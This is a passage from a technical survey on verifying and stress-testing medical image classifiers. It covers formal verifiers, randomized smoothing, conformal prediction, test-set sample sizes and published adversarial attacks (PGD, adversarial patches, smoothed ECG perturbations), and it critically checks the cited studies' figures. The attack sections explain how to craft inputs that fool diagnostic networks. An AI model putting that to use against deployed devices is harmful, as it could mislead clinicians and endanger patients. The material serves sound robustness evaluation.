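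Researchers often need to shrink images before they can verify networks on them. MedMNIST v2, a collection by Yang and colleagues, provides images that are already shrunk for twelve 2D and six 3D tasks. *Verification of Medical Image Classifiers under Clinically Aligned Perturbations*, an unreviewed 2026 report by DiSanto and Khodapanah Aghdam, used the collection's chest X-rays and skin photographs, both at 28 × 28 pixels.

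For each task, they trained a fully connected network with two layers of 128 units and a small convolutional network, which slides the same few filters across the whole image. They picked 20 test images that each network classified correctly. Applying two sizes of L-infinity noise and two sizes of brightness shift to each image gave 320 problems in total, and they ran both Marabou and α,β-CROWN on all of them.

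| | α,β-CROWN: proved | α,β-CROWN: violated | α,β-CROWN: unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marabou: proved | 200 | 0 | 0 |
| Marabou: violated | 0 | 49 | 0 |
| Marabou: unknown | 6 | 62 | 3 |

With a limit of 120 seconds per problem, Marabou left 71 problems undecided. α,β-CROWN settled 68 of those, 62 with a counterexample and six with a proof, so its advantage was mostly in finding faults.

The networks performed poorly, labelling 83% of the chest images and 69% to 71% of the skin images correctly. About two thirds of the photographs in the skin collection show ordinary moles, so a program that labelled everything a mole would do nearly as well. The researchers ran verification only on correctly classified images, so the high share of proofs does not reflect the networks' low accuracy.

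DiSanto and Khodapanah Aghdam conclude that brightness shifts expose worse failures than pixel noise and are harder to verify. But a brightness shift cannot expose worse failures than noise of the same size. Brightening the whole image by 5 grey levels changes every pixel by 5, which L-infinity noise of size 5 also allows. Every counterexample for brightness is therefore also a counterexample for noise, and every proof for noise also covers brightness.

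Most of the experiment used different sizes for noise and brightness changes. The chest images had noise of 1 and 3 grey levels but brightness shifts of 5 and 10. The report's main example is the convolutional chest network, which produced 23 counterexamples under brightness shifts and one under noise, but the larger shifts can explain this difference. Only the skin images had both changes at the same size, 5 grey levels. Each row below covers 40 runs because each of the two tools was run on 20 images.

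| Skin network | Change of up to 5 grey levels | Proved | Violated | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | Noise | 34 | 6 | 0 |
| Fully connected | Brightness | 33 | 7 | 0 |
| Convolutional | Noise | 4 | 14 | 22 |
| Convolutional | Brightness | 8 | 21 | 11 |

For the convolutional network, brightness changes produced half as many unknowns as noise of equal size, so they were easier to verify, as one would expect from a specification with a single free value. The tools found more counterexamples for brightness than for noise, so the 22 unknowns under noise must include some violations that the tools missed.

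The two rows for the fully connected network can't both be right if they concern the same 20 images, because brightness produced one more violation than noise and there were no unknowns. The odd numbers are also suspicious, because each count must be even if two tools settle every problem and always agree.

The totals do not match either. According to the text, the 640 runs gave 416 proofs, 145 counterexamples and 79 unknowns, but the comparison of the two tools adds up to 406, 160 and 74. The two sets may come from different versions of the experiment, and small differences in them are unreliable.

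Some findings do not depend on these details. Both tools proved that noise of one grey level cannot change either network's label for any of the 20 chest images. For brightness shifts of up to 10 grey levels, 40 runs on the convolutional chest network produced 19 counterexamples and only 6 proofs. The network was sensitive to a shift that a radiologist would hardly notice, even though its training had included small random changes in brightness.

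Worst-case robustness may also be the wrong measure. *Probabilistic Robustness in Medical Image Classification* (2026), another study on MedMNIST v2, argues that it is more practical to estimate the probability that a realistic random change alters the label. This approach suits scanner noise better than it suits a systematic change in exposure, which affects every patient in the same way.

### Three-dimensional scans

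A segmentation network labels every voxel, so verifying it on one scan means checking thousands of classifications at once. *Quantifying Robustness of Medical Image Segmentation Networks Using TensorStars* (Stuart and Duggirala, 2025) does this for a network that marks kidneys. The network is a U-Net, a common design in medical imaging that first shrinks the scan to find large features, then enlarges it to label single voxels. Shortcuts carry fine detail from the shrinking half of the network to the enlarging half.

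The researchers trained the network on scans from 30 patients, reduced from 128 voxels a side to 32. If a scan covers 40 centimetres of the body, each voxel is then more than a centimetre wide. Even at this resolution, the network performs about 460,000 ReLU operations per scan, whereas the aircraft networks in the verifier competition have 300 units each.

TensorStars are star sets whose anchor and generators are three-dimensional arrays. The verifier keeps a single approximate star, solving two linear programs for each ReLU and adding one generator for each unstable ReLU. Graphics processors and parallel computing made the verifier about eleven times faster. Newcomb and Ochoa describe another way to save time on segmentation networks, by solving fewer of the linear programs and accepting looser bounds.

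A single yes-or-no answer would be of little use for a whole scan, since one changed voxel at the edge of a kidney is harmless. Stuart and Duggirala instead define a measure called fragility:

fragility = number of voxels whose label can change / number of voxels labelled as kidney in the unaltered scan

In one scan the network labelled about 168 voxels as kidney. When the researchers altered 50 voxels, the labels of 42 voxels could change, so the fragility was 42/168 = 0.25. Dividing by all 32,768 voxels instead would give 0.13%. Fragility can exceed 1 because background voxels can also change. The measure does not show where the changes are, so a slightly blurred outline can score the same as a missing tumour.

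The researchers tested three reference scans with three kinds of change: darkening the brightest voxels, beam hardening and altering a small patch. Beam hardening produced the highest fragility, 0.33. In some runs, labels changed in layers of the scan they had not altered.

The sets of altered scans differed from what their names suggest. In the paper's example of darkening, a voxel with a brightness of 200 on a scale of 255 may take any value from 0 to 1, which makes it almost black. Dimming it by up to half a percent, by contrast, would leave it between 199 and 200. In the beam-hardening runs that finished, the centre of a thin slice was 50 to 51 units darker than in the original, so the set was hardly larger than one altered scan. Tests with a wider range, 50 to 150 units over more layers, ran out of memory on all three scans.

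Almost all the voxels that changed label changed in every scan in the set, so running the network once on any of the altered scans would have revealed them without a verifier. The proof adds a guarantee that hardly any other voxel changes label in any scan in the set. At most three voxels per run remained uncertain.

Of the 38 runs, 31 finished, taking between 44 minutes and 159 hours on a 32-core computer. Four were still running after a week and three ran out of memory. The time depended heavily on the number of unstable ReLUs. One beam-hardening run started with a single generator, ended with 1,278 and took more than 83 hours. Even in that run, the generator count suggests that well under 1% of the ReLUs were unstable, so verifying a set with more variation could take much longer.

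Stuart and Duggirala estimate that scans with 512 voxels a side would need at least a thousandfold gain in efficiency, which may be optimistic. Such a scan has 4,096 times as many voxels, so the quickest run would take about 125 days even if the time grew only in proportion to the number of voxels. The linear programs would probably grow too, adding to that time.

They tried to switch to α,β-CROWN, the winner of the verifier competition, but could not get it to work on the U-Net. The verifier's developers confirmed that they had not tested it on three-dimensional inputs.

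In *NNV3*, Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues (2026) describe a new version of the NNV verifier that handles 3D inputs with a similar kind of star set. They tested it on ten four-frame videos of handwritten digits, allowing every pixel in every frame to change by up to one, two or three grey levels. At each of these limits, NNV3 proved robustness for seven videos, in about 36 seconds on average. Its approximations were too loose to determine whether the network was robust on the other three.

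These videos are a limited substitute for a scan. For lung X-ray segmentation, Tumlin and colleagues use only a probabilistic mode, which allows a small chance of error. NNV3 also does not support attention layers, the central component of transformers, so it cannot verify the many recent imaging models that use them.

NNV3 can also account for some differences between the network that is verified and the one that runs on a device. Manufacturers often store weights with fewer digits so that a network fits on a small chip. NNV3 can treat each weight as a range and prove that no rounding within that range changes the label. For rounding to about 8 bits in one layer, it proved this for 69 of 100 images of handwritten digits, compared with 13 for an earlier method. A real device would round every layer, and the proofs get much slower when several layers vary.

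NNV3 does better on short lists of numbers. On census records, it proved that changing only a sensitive attribute could not alter the decision for 89% of people with one network and 87% with another, in under a second each. When the other values could also vary by up to 0.1, the figures fell to 22% and 27%. A hospital risk score based on age, blood pressure and a few blood tests has similar inputs, so proofs of equal treatment should be practical there.

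### What happens after retraining

A manufacturer needs new certificates when it retrains its network, perhaps to add data from a new hospital's patients. It might hope, however, that the same training method will produce about the same share of certified images.

Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, tested this hope on two non-medical tasks. They trained ten networks to read handwritten digits and ten to detect frost in pictures of Mars. The networks in each group differed only in their random seed, a number that determines the starting weights and the order of the training images. Le and Cao then ran α,β-CROWN on every network, using the same 100 test images within each group and a limit of five minutes per image.

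The digit networks were almost equally accurate, averaging 99.47% with a standard deviation of 0.057 percentage points. But the share of images certified at ε = 0.007 varied widely, averaging 54.3% with a standard deviation of 28.9 points. The largest gap between two networks was 83 points, so someone who trained only one network could have reported almost any level of robustness.

"Extreme variance" describes the Mars frost networks less well than the digit networks. The frost networks had smaller standard deviations, between 4.9 and 11.8 points, and much of this variation could be luck with individual images. If each network had an independent 50% chance of a proof on each of 100 images, the standard deviation would already be 5 points.

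A low score also doesn't show that a network is fragile. Le and Cao counted only the images for which the verifier finished a proof in time, so some low-scoring networks may have been as robust as the others but harder to verify. They also used ordinary training, and networks trained to be verifiable might vary less between seeds. That possibility weakens their comparison with eleven earlier papers, whose improvements in certified robustness were mostly smaller than the variation between seeds.

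Le and Cao object that the obvious remedy, training ten networks and keeping the best one, amounts to tuning on the test set, and that the chosen network may do no better on new images. To check, they split the 100 images in half and compared each network's scores on the two halves. For digits, the correlation was at least 0.97, so the best networks on one half were also the best on the other. For frost, the correlation ranged from 0.31 to 0.83.

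Their objection is strong when researchers want to show that a training method works, but weaker for a manufacturer, which sells one fixed network and needs to know how that network behaves. Choosing the best of ten is reasonable if the manufacturer then measures the share of certified images in data from patients it did not use for the choice. It would have to repeat this measurement after every update, because an update that slightly improves accuracy could greatly reduce certified robustness.

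### What researchers have verified so far

The table lists the main experiments in order of input size, with the two non-medical ones at the end. Researchers trained all the medical networks themselves, on public or clinical-trial data, and none is a commercial device. A dash means there is no comparable time.

| Study | Input | Network | Property | Settled | Time per problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
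| Kushner and colleagues | 14 values | Two layers of 8 units | More insulin never raises predicted glucose | All 3 networks: 1 proved, 2 violated | – |
| Baninajjar and colleagues, heart | 320 values | One filter layer and 40 units | Label stable under noise | Up to 34 times as many proofs after simplification | – |
| DiSanto and Khodapanah Aghdam | 28 × 28 pixels | Two layers of 128 units, or a small convolutional network | Label stable under noise or brightness shift | α,β-CROWN 317 of 320, Marabou 249 of 320 | Marabou: up to 120 seconds |
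| Baninajjar and colleagues, seizures | 2,048 values | Two filter layers and 40 units | Label stable under noise | Up to 24 times as many proofs after simplification | – |
| Stuart and Duggirala | 32 × 32 × 32 voxels | U-Net, about 460,000 ReLUs | Number of voxels that can change label | 31 of 38 runs finished | 44 minutes to 159 hours |
| Le and Cao, digits (not medical) | 28 × 28 pixels | Residual network with four layers | Label stable under noise, ε = 0.007 | 54% proved on average | Up to 5 minutes |
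| Tumlin and colleagues, digit videos (not medical) | 4 frames | 3D convolutional network | Label stable under noise of 1 to 3 grey levels | 7 of 10 proved | About 36 seconds |

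## Statistical guarantees and the sample sizes they need

The largest medical network in those experiments processed scans of only 32 × 32 × 32 voxels, and some of its proofs took days. Developers can get guarantees for much larger networks if they accept a small, stated chance of error. Statistical methods run the network thousands of times and count the results, so their running time depends on the network's speed and hardly at all on how many of its ReLUs are unstable. Depending on the method, the chance of error applies to the sampling, the patients or the altered images.

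### Voting over noisy copies

In randomized smoothing, chance enters only through the sampling, and the guarantee covers every image in an L2 ball. The usual version comes from *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019). Given a classifier f and an image x, the program takes these steps:

1. It makes a small batch of copies of x, adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel, and picks the label A that f gives most often.
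2. It makes n fresh noisy copies and counts how many of them f labels A.
3. From that count it computes a lower limit pA on the probability that f labels a random noisy copy A. The limit may be too high in, say, 0.1% of cases.
4. If pA is above one half, it returns A along with a certified radius R. Otherwise it gives no answer.

The radius is

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(pA)

where Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on a standard bell curve that has a share p of the curve below it. With σ = 0.25 and pA = 0.99, R is 0.25 × 2.33 = 0.58. No change to the image with an L2 norm below 0.58 can then change the outcome of the vote.

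The proof uses the half-space reasoning from the section on network and image size. If f mislabels 1% of the noisy copies, the share of votes for A falls fastest when those errors lie beyond a flat boundary 2.33 standard deviations away and the attack moves straight toward it. A move of 0.3 covers 1.2 standard deviations, leaving 1.13, so at least 87% of the copies still get the label A. The share can't fall to 50% until the move reaches 0.58.

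This argument doesn't depend on what is inside f, so the method works for transformers as well as ReLU networks, but it requires running the network many times. The table assumes a 0.1% chance of error and the best case, in which f gives every copy the same label.

| Noisy copies | Lower limit pA | Certified radius at σ = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.933 | 0.38 |
| 1,000 | 0.9931 | 0.62 |
| 10,000 | 0.99931 | 0.80 |
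| 100,000 | 0.999931 | 0.95 |

If one run takes 10 milliseconds, running 100,000 copies of an X-ray takes about 17 minutes. The chance of error applies to each X-ray separately, so a hospital that certifies 10,000 of them can expect up to about ten false certificates.

### How little the radius covers on a large image

If a change affects every pixel equally, an L2 radius of 0.58 lets each pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1, change by at most 0.58 divided by the square root of the number of input values. This is a small change for an image with many input values.

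| Input values | Uniform change covered by R = 0.58, in grey levels out of 255 |
|---|---|
| 784 | 5.3 |
| 50,176 | 0.66 |
| 150,528 | 0.38 |
| 134,217,728 | 0.013 |

On a colour image with 224 pixels a side, the certificate doesn't even cover brightening the whole image by one grey level.

Other kinds of noise don't solve this. *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* (Kumar, Levine and colleagues, 2020) covers a broad class of methods that add noise independently to each of d input values. It proves that for any p above 2, the largest radius such a method can certify in the Lp norm shrinks at least as fast as 1/d^(1/2 − 1/p). For the L-infinity norm, where p is infinite, this rate is 1/√d, as in the table. For noise drawn uniformly from a box, the limit shrinks faster, like 1/d.

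*Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2024) cites an upper limit on the L2 radius that contains the factor 5/√d, and concludes that the radius diminishes as d grows. This is misleading for Gaussian noise with a fixed σ. The formula multiplies 5/√d by roughly the total length of the noise, which is about σ√d, so the limit stays near 5σ at every image size and the radius doesn't have to shrink. However, the same radius allows less change per pixel when there are more pixels.

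A developer could raise σ to get a larger radius, but then f has to classify noisier images. Even σ = 0.25 adds noise of about 64 grey levels at each pixel. The faint spot of 4 × 4 pixels with a contrast of 0.03 has an L2 norm of only 0.12. At this noise level, an ideal program given the spot's exact location can tell a noisy copy with the spot from one without it only 59% of the time. Averaging over many copies does not help if the certified radius is 0.58, because the ball then includes the same X-ray without the spot.

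*Projected Randomized Smoothing for Certified Adversarial Robustness* (2023) presents a method meant to enlarge the certified region by projecting images into a lower-dimensional space and adding the noise there. The projection removes features that vary little across the data, which an attacker could otherwise exploit. This is risky for medical images because the projection could also remove a small, rare lesion, which may contribute little to the variation across a dataset.

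The certificate also covers only the smoothed classifier, which is the whole procedure of adding noise and voting. If a manufacturer certifies that procedure but ships the original network because it is thousands of times faster, the certificate does not apply to the product. The accuracy figures would also have to be measured on the smoothed classifier.

### Certifying a network's stated confidence

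Medical researchers have adapted smoothing to segmentation, using diffusion models (networks trained to remove noise), and to models that combine images and text. All of this work concerns labels, but a doctor may also rely on the probability the network outputs, which an attack can change without changing the label.

A network is well calibrated if its predictions with a stated confidence of 80% are right 80% of the time. Fillioux, Christodoulidis and colleagues (2026), in *CalCErt*, sort predictions into bins by stated confidence and try to bound the miscalibration in each bin, which is the gap between average confidence and accuracy. Their bound for changes up to an L2 radius R is

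miscalibration on unaltered images + √(ln(2/α) / 2m) + L·R

Here m is the number of images in the bin and α is 0.05. The middle term allows for sampling error and is 0.14 for 100 images and 0.04 for 1,000. L is the steepest gradient of the confidence at any image in the bin. The method doesn't require retraining or noisy copies of the images.

The bound was tested on 11 MedMNIST tasks with R = 0.1. On the eight tasks where the training and test images were alike, miscalibration under attack stayed within the bound in 90% to 99% of bins. Simpler bounds, based only on miscalibration measured on altered images, held in fewer than half of the bins.

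Much of this success comes from the bound being loose. With a ResNet-18, a common image network, the bound differed from the actual miscalibration by 0.44 to 0.59 on average. Under a bound of 0.5, predictions made with 80% confidence could be right as little as 30% of the time.

The "certified" bound is not a proof, because it is based on the gradient, which measures how fast the confidence changes at the image itself. That rate can be very different a short distance away. Suppose a network with two labels has a margin of 10, which falls by 200 per unit of distance in the worst direction. Its confidence is 99.995%. The curve that converts margins into probabilities is nearly flat there, so the method predicts that the confidence will change by at most 0.1 percentage points within the radius. But the margin can fall by 20 within that radius, to −10, which makes the network 99.995% confident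 in the wrong label.

The justification for the middle term also has a gap. The term comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits the difference between a sample average and the true average of the same population. Fillioux and colleagues apply it to the difference between accuracy on unaltered images and accuracy under attack, but an attack that flips labels can lower accuracy by any amount, however large the sample is.

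Fillioux and colleagues call the work an exploratory first step, and it may be useful for estimation. The bound for the ResNet-18 held in as few as 23% of bins on three abdominal organ tasks where the training and test images differ.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction replaces a single label with a set of labels and guarantees how often the set contains the right one, but it doesn't protect against attacks. Most developers use split conformal prediction, which needs n calibration patients who have known correct labels and were not in the training data.

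For each calibration patient, the program computes a score that is high when the network does badly, such as one minus the probability the network gave the correct label. It sorts the scores from lowest to highest and takes the one at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, as the threshold, where n is the number of calibration patients and α is the error rate the hospital will accept. For a new patient, it returns every label whose score is at or below the threshold.

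Suppose n is 99 and α is 10%, so the threshold is the 90th smallest score, say 0.7. The set then includes every label to which the network gives a probability of at least 0.3. An X-ray given a 0.9 probability of pneumonia gets the set {pneumonia}. One given 0.6 gets both labels, and a doctor has to decide.

The guarantee is

P(correct label is in the set) ≥ 1 − α

The proof assumes only that the calibration patients and the new patient are exchangeable, meaning that every order in which they could have arrived is equally likely. The new patient's score is then equally likely to take any of the 100 places among all the scores, and in 90 of these places it is no higher than the threshold. The guarantee holds even if the network is bad, but a bad network produces larger sets. When there are only two labels, a set containing both always includes the correct one but doesn't help anyone choose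 between them.

### An average over patients

The probability in the guarantee is an average over patients, so the guarantee can hold even when results are very poor for some of them. Suppose 900 of 1,000 patients are in a majority group and 100 are in a minority group. If the sets contain the correct label for 95% of the majority and 45% of the minority, they contain it for 855 + 45 = 900 patients, which is the promised 90%.

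A guarantee that holds across all patients can still fail for those who have the disease. If 5% of patients have pneumonia, a program that always returns the set {no pneumonia} is right for 95% of patients, so it satisfies a 90% guarantee while missing everyone with pneumonia. A developer can prevent this by calibrating separately for patients with and without pneumonia, or for each group of patients. Each group then needs its own calibration data, with at least 99 cases for an error rate of 1%. With fewer cases, the threshold's position would fall past the end of the ranked list of calibration scores.

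The guarantee also averages over possible calibration sets, but a hospital has only one. With a target of 90%, the hospital's real rate will usually be between 83% and 95% if it has 99 calibration patients, and between 88% and 92% if it has 1,000.

If the mix of patients changes, the guarantee no longer holds, because new patients are not exchangeable with the old ones. In the example above, if the minority grows from 10% to 50% of patients, the sets contain the correct label for only 70% of patients, even though the network and the kinds of patients within each group haven't changed. A new scanner can have the same effect. The output won't show the drop, so the hospital would have to collect new labelled cases to detect it.

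### Safe outlines for organs and polyps

For segmentation, the natural equivalent of a set of labels is a region large enough to contain the structure. *Conformal confidence sets for biomedical image segmentation* (Davenport, 2024) computes two regions for polyps, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. With a chosen probability, the inner region lies completely inside the polyp and the outer region contains all of it.

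To find the inner region, the program takes the highest score the network gave to any pixel outside the true polyp in each calibration image, and sets a threshold from those maximums. A pixel in a new image enters the inner region only if its score is above the threshold. The outer region reverses this procedure, using pixels inside the true polyp. The network's scores made the outer region very large because they rise again far from the polyp, so Davenport replaced them with each pixel's distance from the network's predicted outline. He chose this rule using 298 separate images.

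He then divided 1,500 other images at random into 1,000 for calibration and 500 for testing, and repeated this 1,000 times. On average, the regions reached or exceeded the promised rate at every level. Dividing one collection at random ensures that the method's assumption holds, so this result confirms that the method works under that assumption. The experiment didn't test the method at a hospital that contributed no images.

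In *Anatomically-Aware Conformal Prediction for Medical Image Segmentation with Random Walks*, Gaillochet, Desrosiers and Lombaert (2026) use a weaker guarantee, which is that the region contains, on average, at least a chosen share of the organ's pixels. A target of 90% allows the region to miss a tenth of the organ in every patient, or the entire organ in a tenth of patients. They calibrated on only 20 images per task.

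The paper's method first spreads each pixel's probability to other pixels that a large vision model treats as similar, then sets the threshold as usual. The table compares it with the standard method. "Size" is the area of the region relative to the network's original outline. The Dice score measures overlap with the true organ, where 100% is a perfect match.

| Task | Target | Standard: size | Standard: Dice | With spreading: size | With spreading: Dice |
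|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart ultrasound | 90% | 1.4 | 74% | 1.2 | 80% |
| Heart ultrasound | 95% | 8.3 | 21% | 2.7 | 52% |
| Right heart chamber, MRI | 90% | 2.4 | 60% | 1.4 | 81% |
| Right heart chamber, MRI | 95% | 20 | 11% | 3.2 | 50% |
| Pancreas, CT | 90% | 51 | 12% | 4.3 | 50% |
| Pancreas, CT | 95% | 140 | 5% | 16 | 25% |

At a target of 95%, the standard method marks a region 140 times as large as the network's outline of the pancreas. This region almost certainly contains the pancreas, but it is too large for a surgeon to use.

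The small calibration set explains much of this. To guarantee an average miss of at most α on new patients, the method must meet a stricter limit on the n calibration images, ((n + 1)α − 1)/n. With α = 5%, that limit is 4.05% for 100 images but only 0.25% for 20, so with 20 the region must miss almost nothing. Segmentation networks also tend to give nearly every pixel a probability close to 0 or 1, so a slightly lower threshold can make the region cover most of the image. For heart ultrasound at a target of 90%, going from 20 to 100 calibration images raised the new method's Dice score from 80% to 83%.

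The guarantee for the new method is somewhat weaker than in theory, because the theorem assumes that the scoring rule is fixed before anyone looks at the calibration images, and Gaillochet and colleagues tuned the method's settings on those images. For the pancreas at a target of 80%, the regions contained 78% of the organ on average, although with three repetitions the shortfall could be chance. For the MRI and CT tasks, they also used only the slice in which the organ was largest, which would not be known in advance in a clinic.

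### Sampling the perturbation set

The same arithmetic can replace a verifier. Instead of patients, the program samples altered versions of a single image.

*Probabilistic Robustness Analysis in High Dimensional Space* (Hashemi, Sasaki and colleagues, 2025) does this for a U-Net that outlines the lungs on 512 × 512-pixel X-rays. Its program draws 4,000 random images from the perturbation set, runs the network on each, reduces the outputs to fewer dimensions, and builds a convex shape around them. It then draws 8,000 new images, measures how far each output lies outside the shape, and enlarges the shape by the second-largest of these distances.

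With 99.7% confidence, the enlarged shape contains the outputs for at least 99.9% of random images from the set. It can contain fewer only if at most one of the 8,000 samples came from the most extreme 0.1%. On average eight samples would, so the chance of getting one or none is about 0.3%. The program then classifies a pixel as robust if its label is the same throughout the shape.

The analysis took an average of 5.6 minutes per X-ray for a network with 14.8 million parameters. For a second medical network, which reads retinal scans of 304 × 304 pixels, it took 9.8 minutes. α,β-CROWN and NNV ran out of memory on these networks. The sampling method handles inputs with eight times as many values as the kidney scans in minutes instead of hours or days, but each new X-ray needs its own 12,000 runs of the network.

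NNV3's probabilistic mode works similarly. Tumlin and colleagues used 9,230 calibration samples to get 99.9% coverage with 99.9% confidence, so the higher confidence took only about 15% more samples. They checked three properties of an object detector for ordinary photographs, in about two minutes each. They state that the computed set may omit the outputs of some inputs.

### What random samples miss

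An attacker looks for those omitted inputs. In a large image, an attack can quickly find one even when they are too rare for random sampling to find in practice.

In a simple example, a network's margin is a weighted sum of n pixels, with weights of equal size but mixed signs, and each pixel can change by up to ε. In the worst case, every pixel changes by ε in the harmful direction and the effects add up. When the changes are random, most of the effects cancel. The worst-case drop in the margin is √(3n) times the standard deviation of the random drop, or 887 times for a 512 × 512 image.

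Suppose the margin is 1.7 and the worst-case drop is 3.4, so the network is easy to fool. Random changes to the input then shift the margin with a standard deviation of only 0.004. All 8,000 samples will have margins very close to 1.7, and the program will report that the network is robust. An attack that follows the gradient reaches the worst case in a single step.

The statistical guarantee is still true in this example, because far more than 99.9% of random images keep their label. That guarantee may be enough for electronic noise in a scanner, but not for deliberate attacks. A developer worried about exposure should sample exposure settings. Because only one value varies, a few hundred samples would cover the range densely.

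Randomized smoothing avoids this problem because its guarantee covers every image in the ball, including the worst one, but that makes it hard to compare with sampling. Hashemi and colleagues tested their sampling method on a network that labels every pixel in street photographs, and compared the results with published figures for smoothing. At an L2 radius of 0.82, sampling left 0.08% of pixels without a guarantee, compared with 39% for one smoothing method and 28% for an improved version. Hashemi and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantees differ and that theirs assumes uniformly distributed changes. Most of the gap may reflect how much easier it is to withstand random changes than deliberate ones.

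### How many cases a test set needs

The simplest statistical guarantee comes from running a device on n independent patients and observing no failures. If the true failure rate were p, the chance of this would be (1 − p)ⁿ. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below p, this chance must be no more than 5%, which gives

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

| Failure rate to rule out | Cases needed with no failures |
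|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 299,572 |
| 1 in a billion | about 3 billion |

Showing with 95% confidence that a model's error rate is below 0.1% requires 2,995 independent test cases if the model makes no errors, and about 4,740 if it makes one. If CheXNet had made no errors on its 420 test images, the test would have shown, with the same confidence, only that its error rate was below about 0.7%.

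The required sample grows further when the failure concerns a particular kind of patient. Showing that a device misses fewer than 1 in 1,000 cases of pneumonia takes 2,995 patients with pneumonia. If 5% of patients have the disease, finding that many means X-raying about 60,000 patients. Ten X-rays of the same patient don't count as ten independent cases. Strictly speaking, patients from one hospital aren't independent cases either if the claim is about all hospitals.

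Errors in the reference labels also limit what a test can show. If 1% of the labels are wrong, even a perfect device will appear to fail ten times in 1,000 cases. Radiologists disagree about pneumonia far more often than that, so larger test sets alone can't establish a very low error rate. Someone would also have to confirm the diagnoses in another way, such as with laboratory tests or by following the patients over time.

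Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA made the general argument in 1993, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. For aircraft, engineers aim for less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Showing this by testing would take about 3 billion hours without a failure, or roughly 340,000 years on one machine.

Butler and Finelli also argued that combining several programs written by separate teams does not avoid the need for extensive testing. If two programs each fail once in 1,000 cases and their failures are independent, both fail together once in a million. But confirming that the failures are independent requires observing millions of cases. Independence is even less plausible for two neural networks trained on the same X-rays, since both may miss the same unusual pneumonia.

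This argument matters less for diagnosis than for devices that act on their own. Doctors who read X-rays make mistakes much more often than once in 1,000 cases, so a few thousand well-labelled patients are enough to show whether a network does better or worse than they do. An insulin pump makes a decision every few minutes, or about 100,000 a year for each patient. If one in 100,000 decisions were a dangerous error, it would happen to the average user about once a year. A proven limit on the pump's dose is worth more than any test set its manufacturer could afford.

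## Attack experiments on medical models

Random samples rarely come close to the worst input in a perturbation set, so an attack searches for that input directly. The standard method, projected gradient descent (PGD), usually needs only a few dozen runs of the network, and researchers have used it on many kinds of medical networks.

### How a gradient attack searches

PGD uses the same mathematics as training. During training, a program measures the network's error on a labelled image with a loss L, which is high when the network gives the correct label y a low probability, and adjusts the weights to lower it. An attacker leaves the weights alone and adjusts the pixels to raise the loss:

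xₜ₊₁ = clip( xₜ + α · sign(∇L(f(xₜ), y)) )

The gradient ∇L has one number per pixel, which is positive if brightening that pixel would raise the loss and negative if darkening it would. The sign function keeps only the direction, so every pixel moves by the same small step α. The clip function then pulls back any pixel that has moved more than ε from its original value, which keeps the image inside the L-infinity ball. The attacker repeats these steps a few dozen times, often from several random starting points.

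This example attacks the two-pixel network from the section on verifiers, with ε = 0.4 and α = 0.1. At the centre, (0.6, 0.4), the margin is 0.7. Lowering x2 reduces the margin and a small change to x1 has no effect, so each step lowers x2 by 0.1. The margin falls to 0.5, 0.3, 0.1 and then −0.1. After four steps the attack reaches (0.6, 0), the counterexample found by algebra.

An older method, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), takes a single step of size ε. If the network is linear throughout the ball, that step lands on the worst input. But a real network's slope changes wherever a ReLU switches, so the worst direction at the start may not be the worst further out. PGD recomputes the direction at every step, though it can still stop at a point where no small change gives a worse input, even if a much worse one lies elsewhere in the ball.

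### What the attacker has to know

An attacker needs the network's weights to compute the gradient. An attack that uses them is called a white-box attack, and a manufacturer can always run one on its own device. Outsiders usually don't have the weights, so they have to use a black-box attack. If they can submit images and see the scores, they can use a trial-and-error method such as the Square attack, which changes random squares of the image and keeps the changes that help. Otherwise, they can train a substitute network for the same task, attack it, and hope that the altered image also fools the real one. This often works, because networks trained for the same task tend to rely on similar features.

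A developer who wants to know whether a fault exists should give the attack full access to the model, since any restriction weakens the search. Black-box results are better evidence of what an outside attacker could do.

### Eyes, lungs, skin and heart traces

In *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems* (2018), Finlayson, Kohane and colleagues attacked three classifiers modelled on well-known published ones. One detects diabetic eye disease in retinal photographs, one detects a collapsed lung in chest X-rays, and one detects melanoma in skin photographs. The attack used 20 steps of PGD with ε = 0.02, which is about five grey levels if pixel values run from 0 to 1.

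The researchers also tried adversarial patches, which are visible stickers that an attacker can put on any image without knowing in advance what it shows. As a control, they pasted patches made from ordinary images that the network strongly associated with the wrong label.

| Images shown to the network | Eye: accuracy | Chest: accuracy | Skin: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 91.0% | 94.9% | 87.6% |
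| PGD, weights known | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| PGD, made on a substitute | 0.01% | 15.1% | 37.9% |
| Adversarial patch, weights known | 0.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Adversarial patch, made on a substitute | 3.9% | 9.7% | 1.4% |
| Ordinary patch | 78.5% | 92.1% | 67.5% |

The control shows that covering part of the image explains little of the damage. The substitute networks had the same architecture as their targets, so this "black-box" attacker still knew a good deal about the targets. Finlayson and colleagues consider that realistic, because most medical classifiers start from one of a few public networks.

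Attacks on heart traces need a different perturbation set. In *Adversarial Examples for Electrocardiograms*, Han, Hu and colleagues (2019) found that ordinary PGD adds square-edged jumps that no heart produces. When clinicians saw 100 pairs of original and altered traces, they picked out the altered one 95% of the time. The researchers therefore searched for changes that still fool the network after smoothing, which averages each point with its neighbours. Clinicians picked out these smoothed traces only 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

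The target was a 13-layer network that had won a 2017 competition for detecting abnormal rhythms, with an accuracy of 88%. The smoothed attack changed the classification of 74% of the traces the network had classified correctly, cutting its accuracy to about 23%. Two clinicians compared 250 altered traces with the originals and judged that, on average, 246.5 still showed the same rhythm, so nearly all of the new classifications were real errors. Averaging can't make a change larger than ε, so the smoothed changes stay inside the ordinary L-infinity ball. A network that fails on them therefore fails the ordinary specification too.

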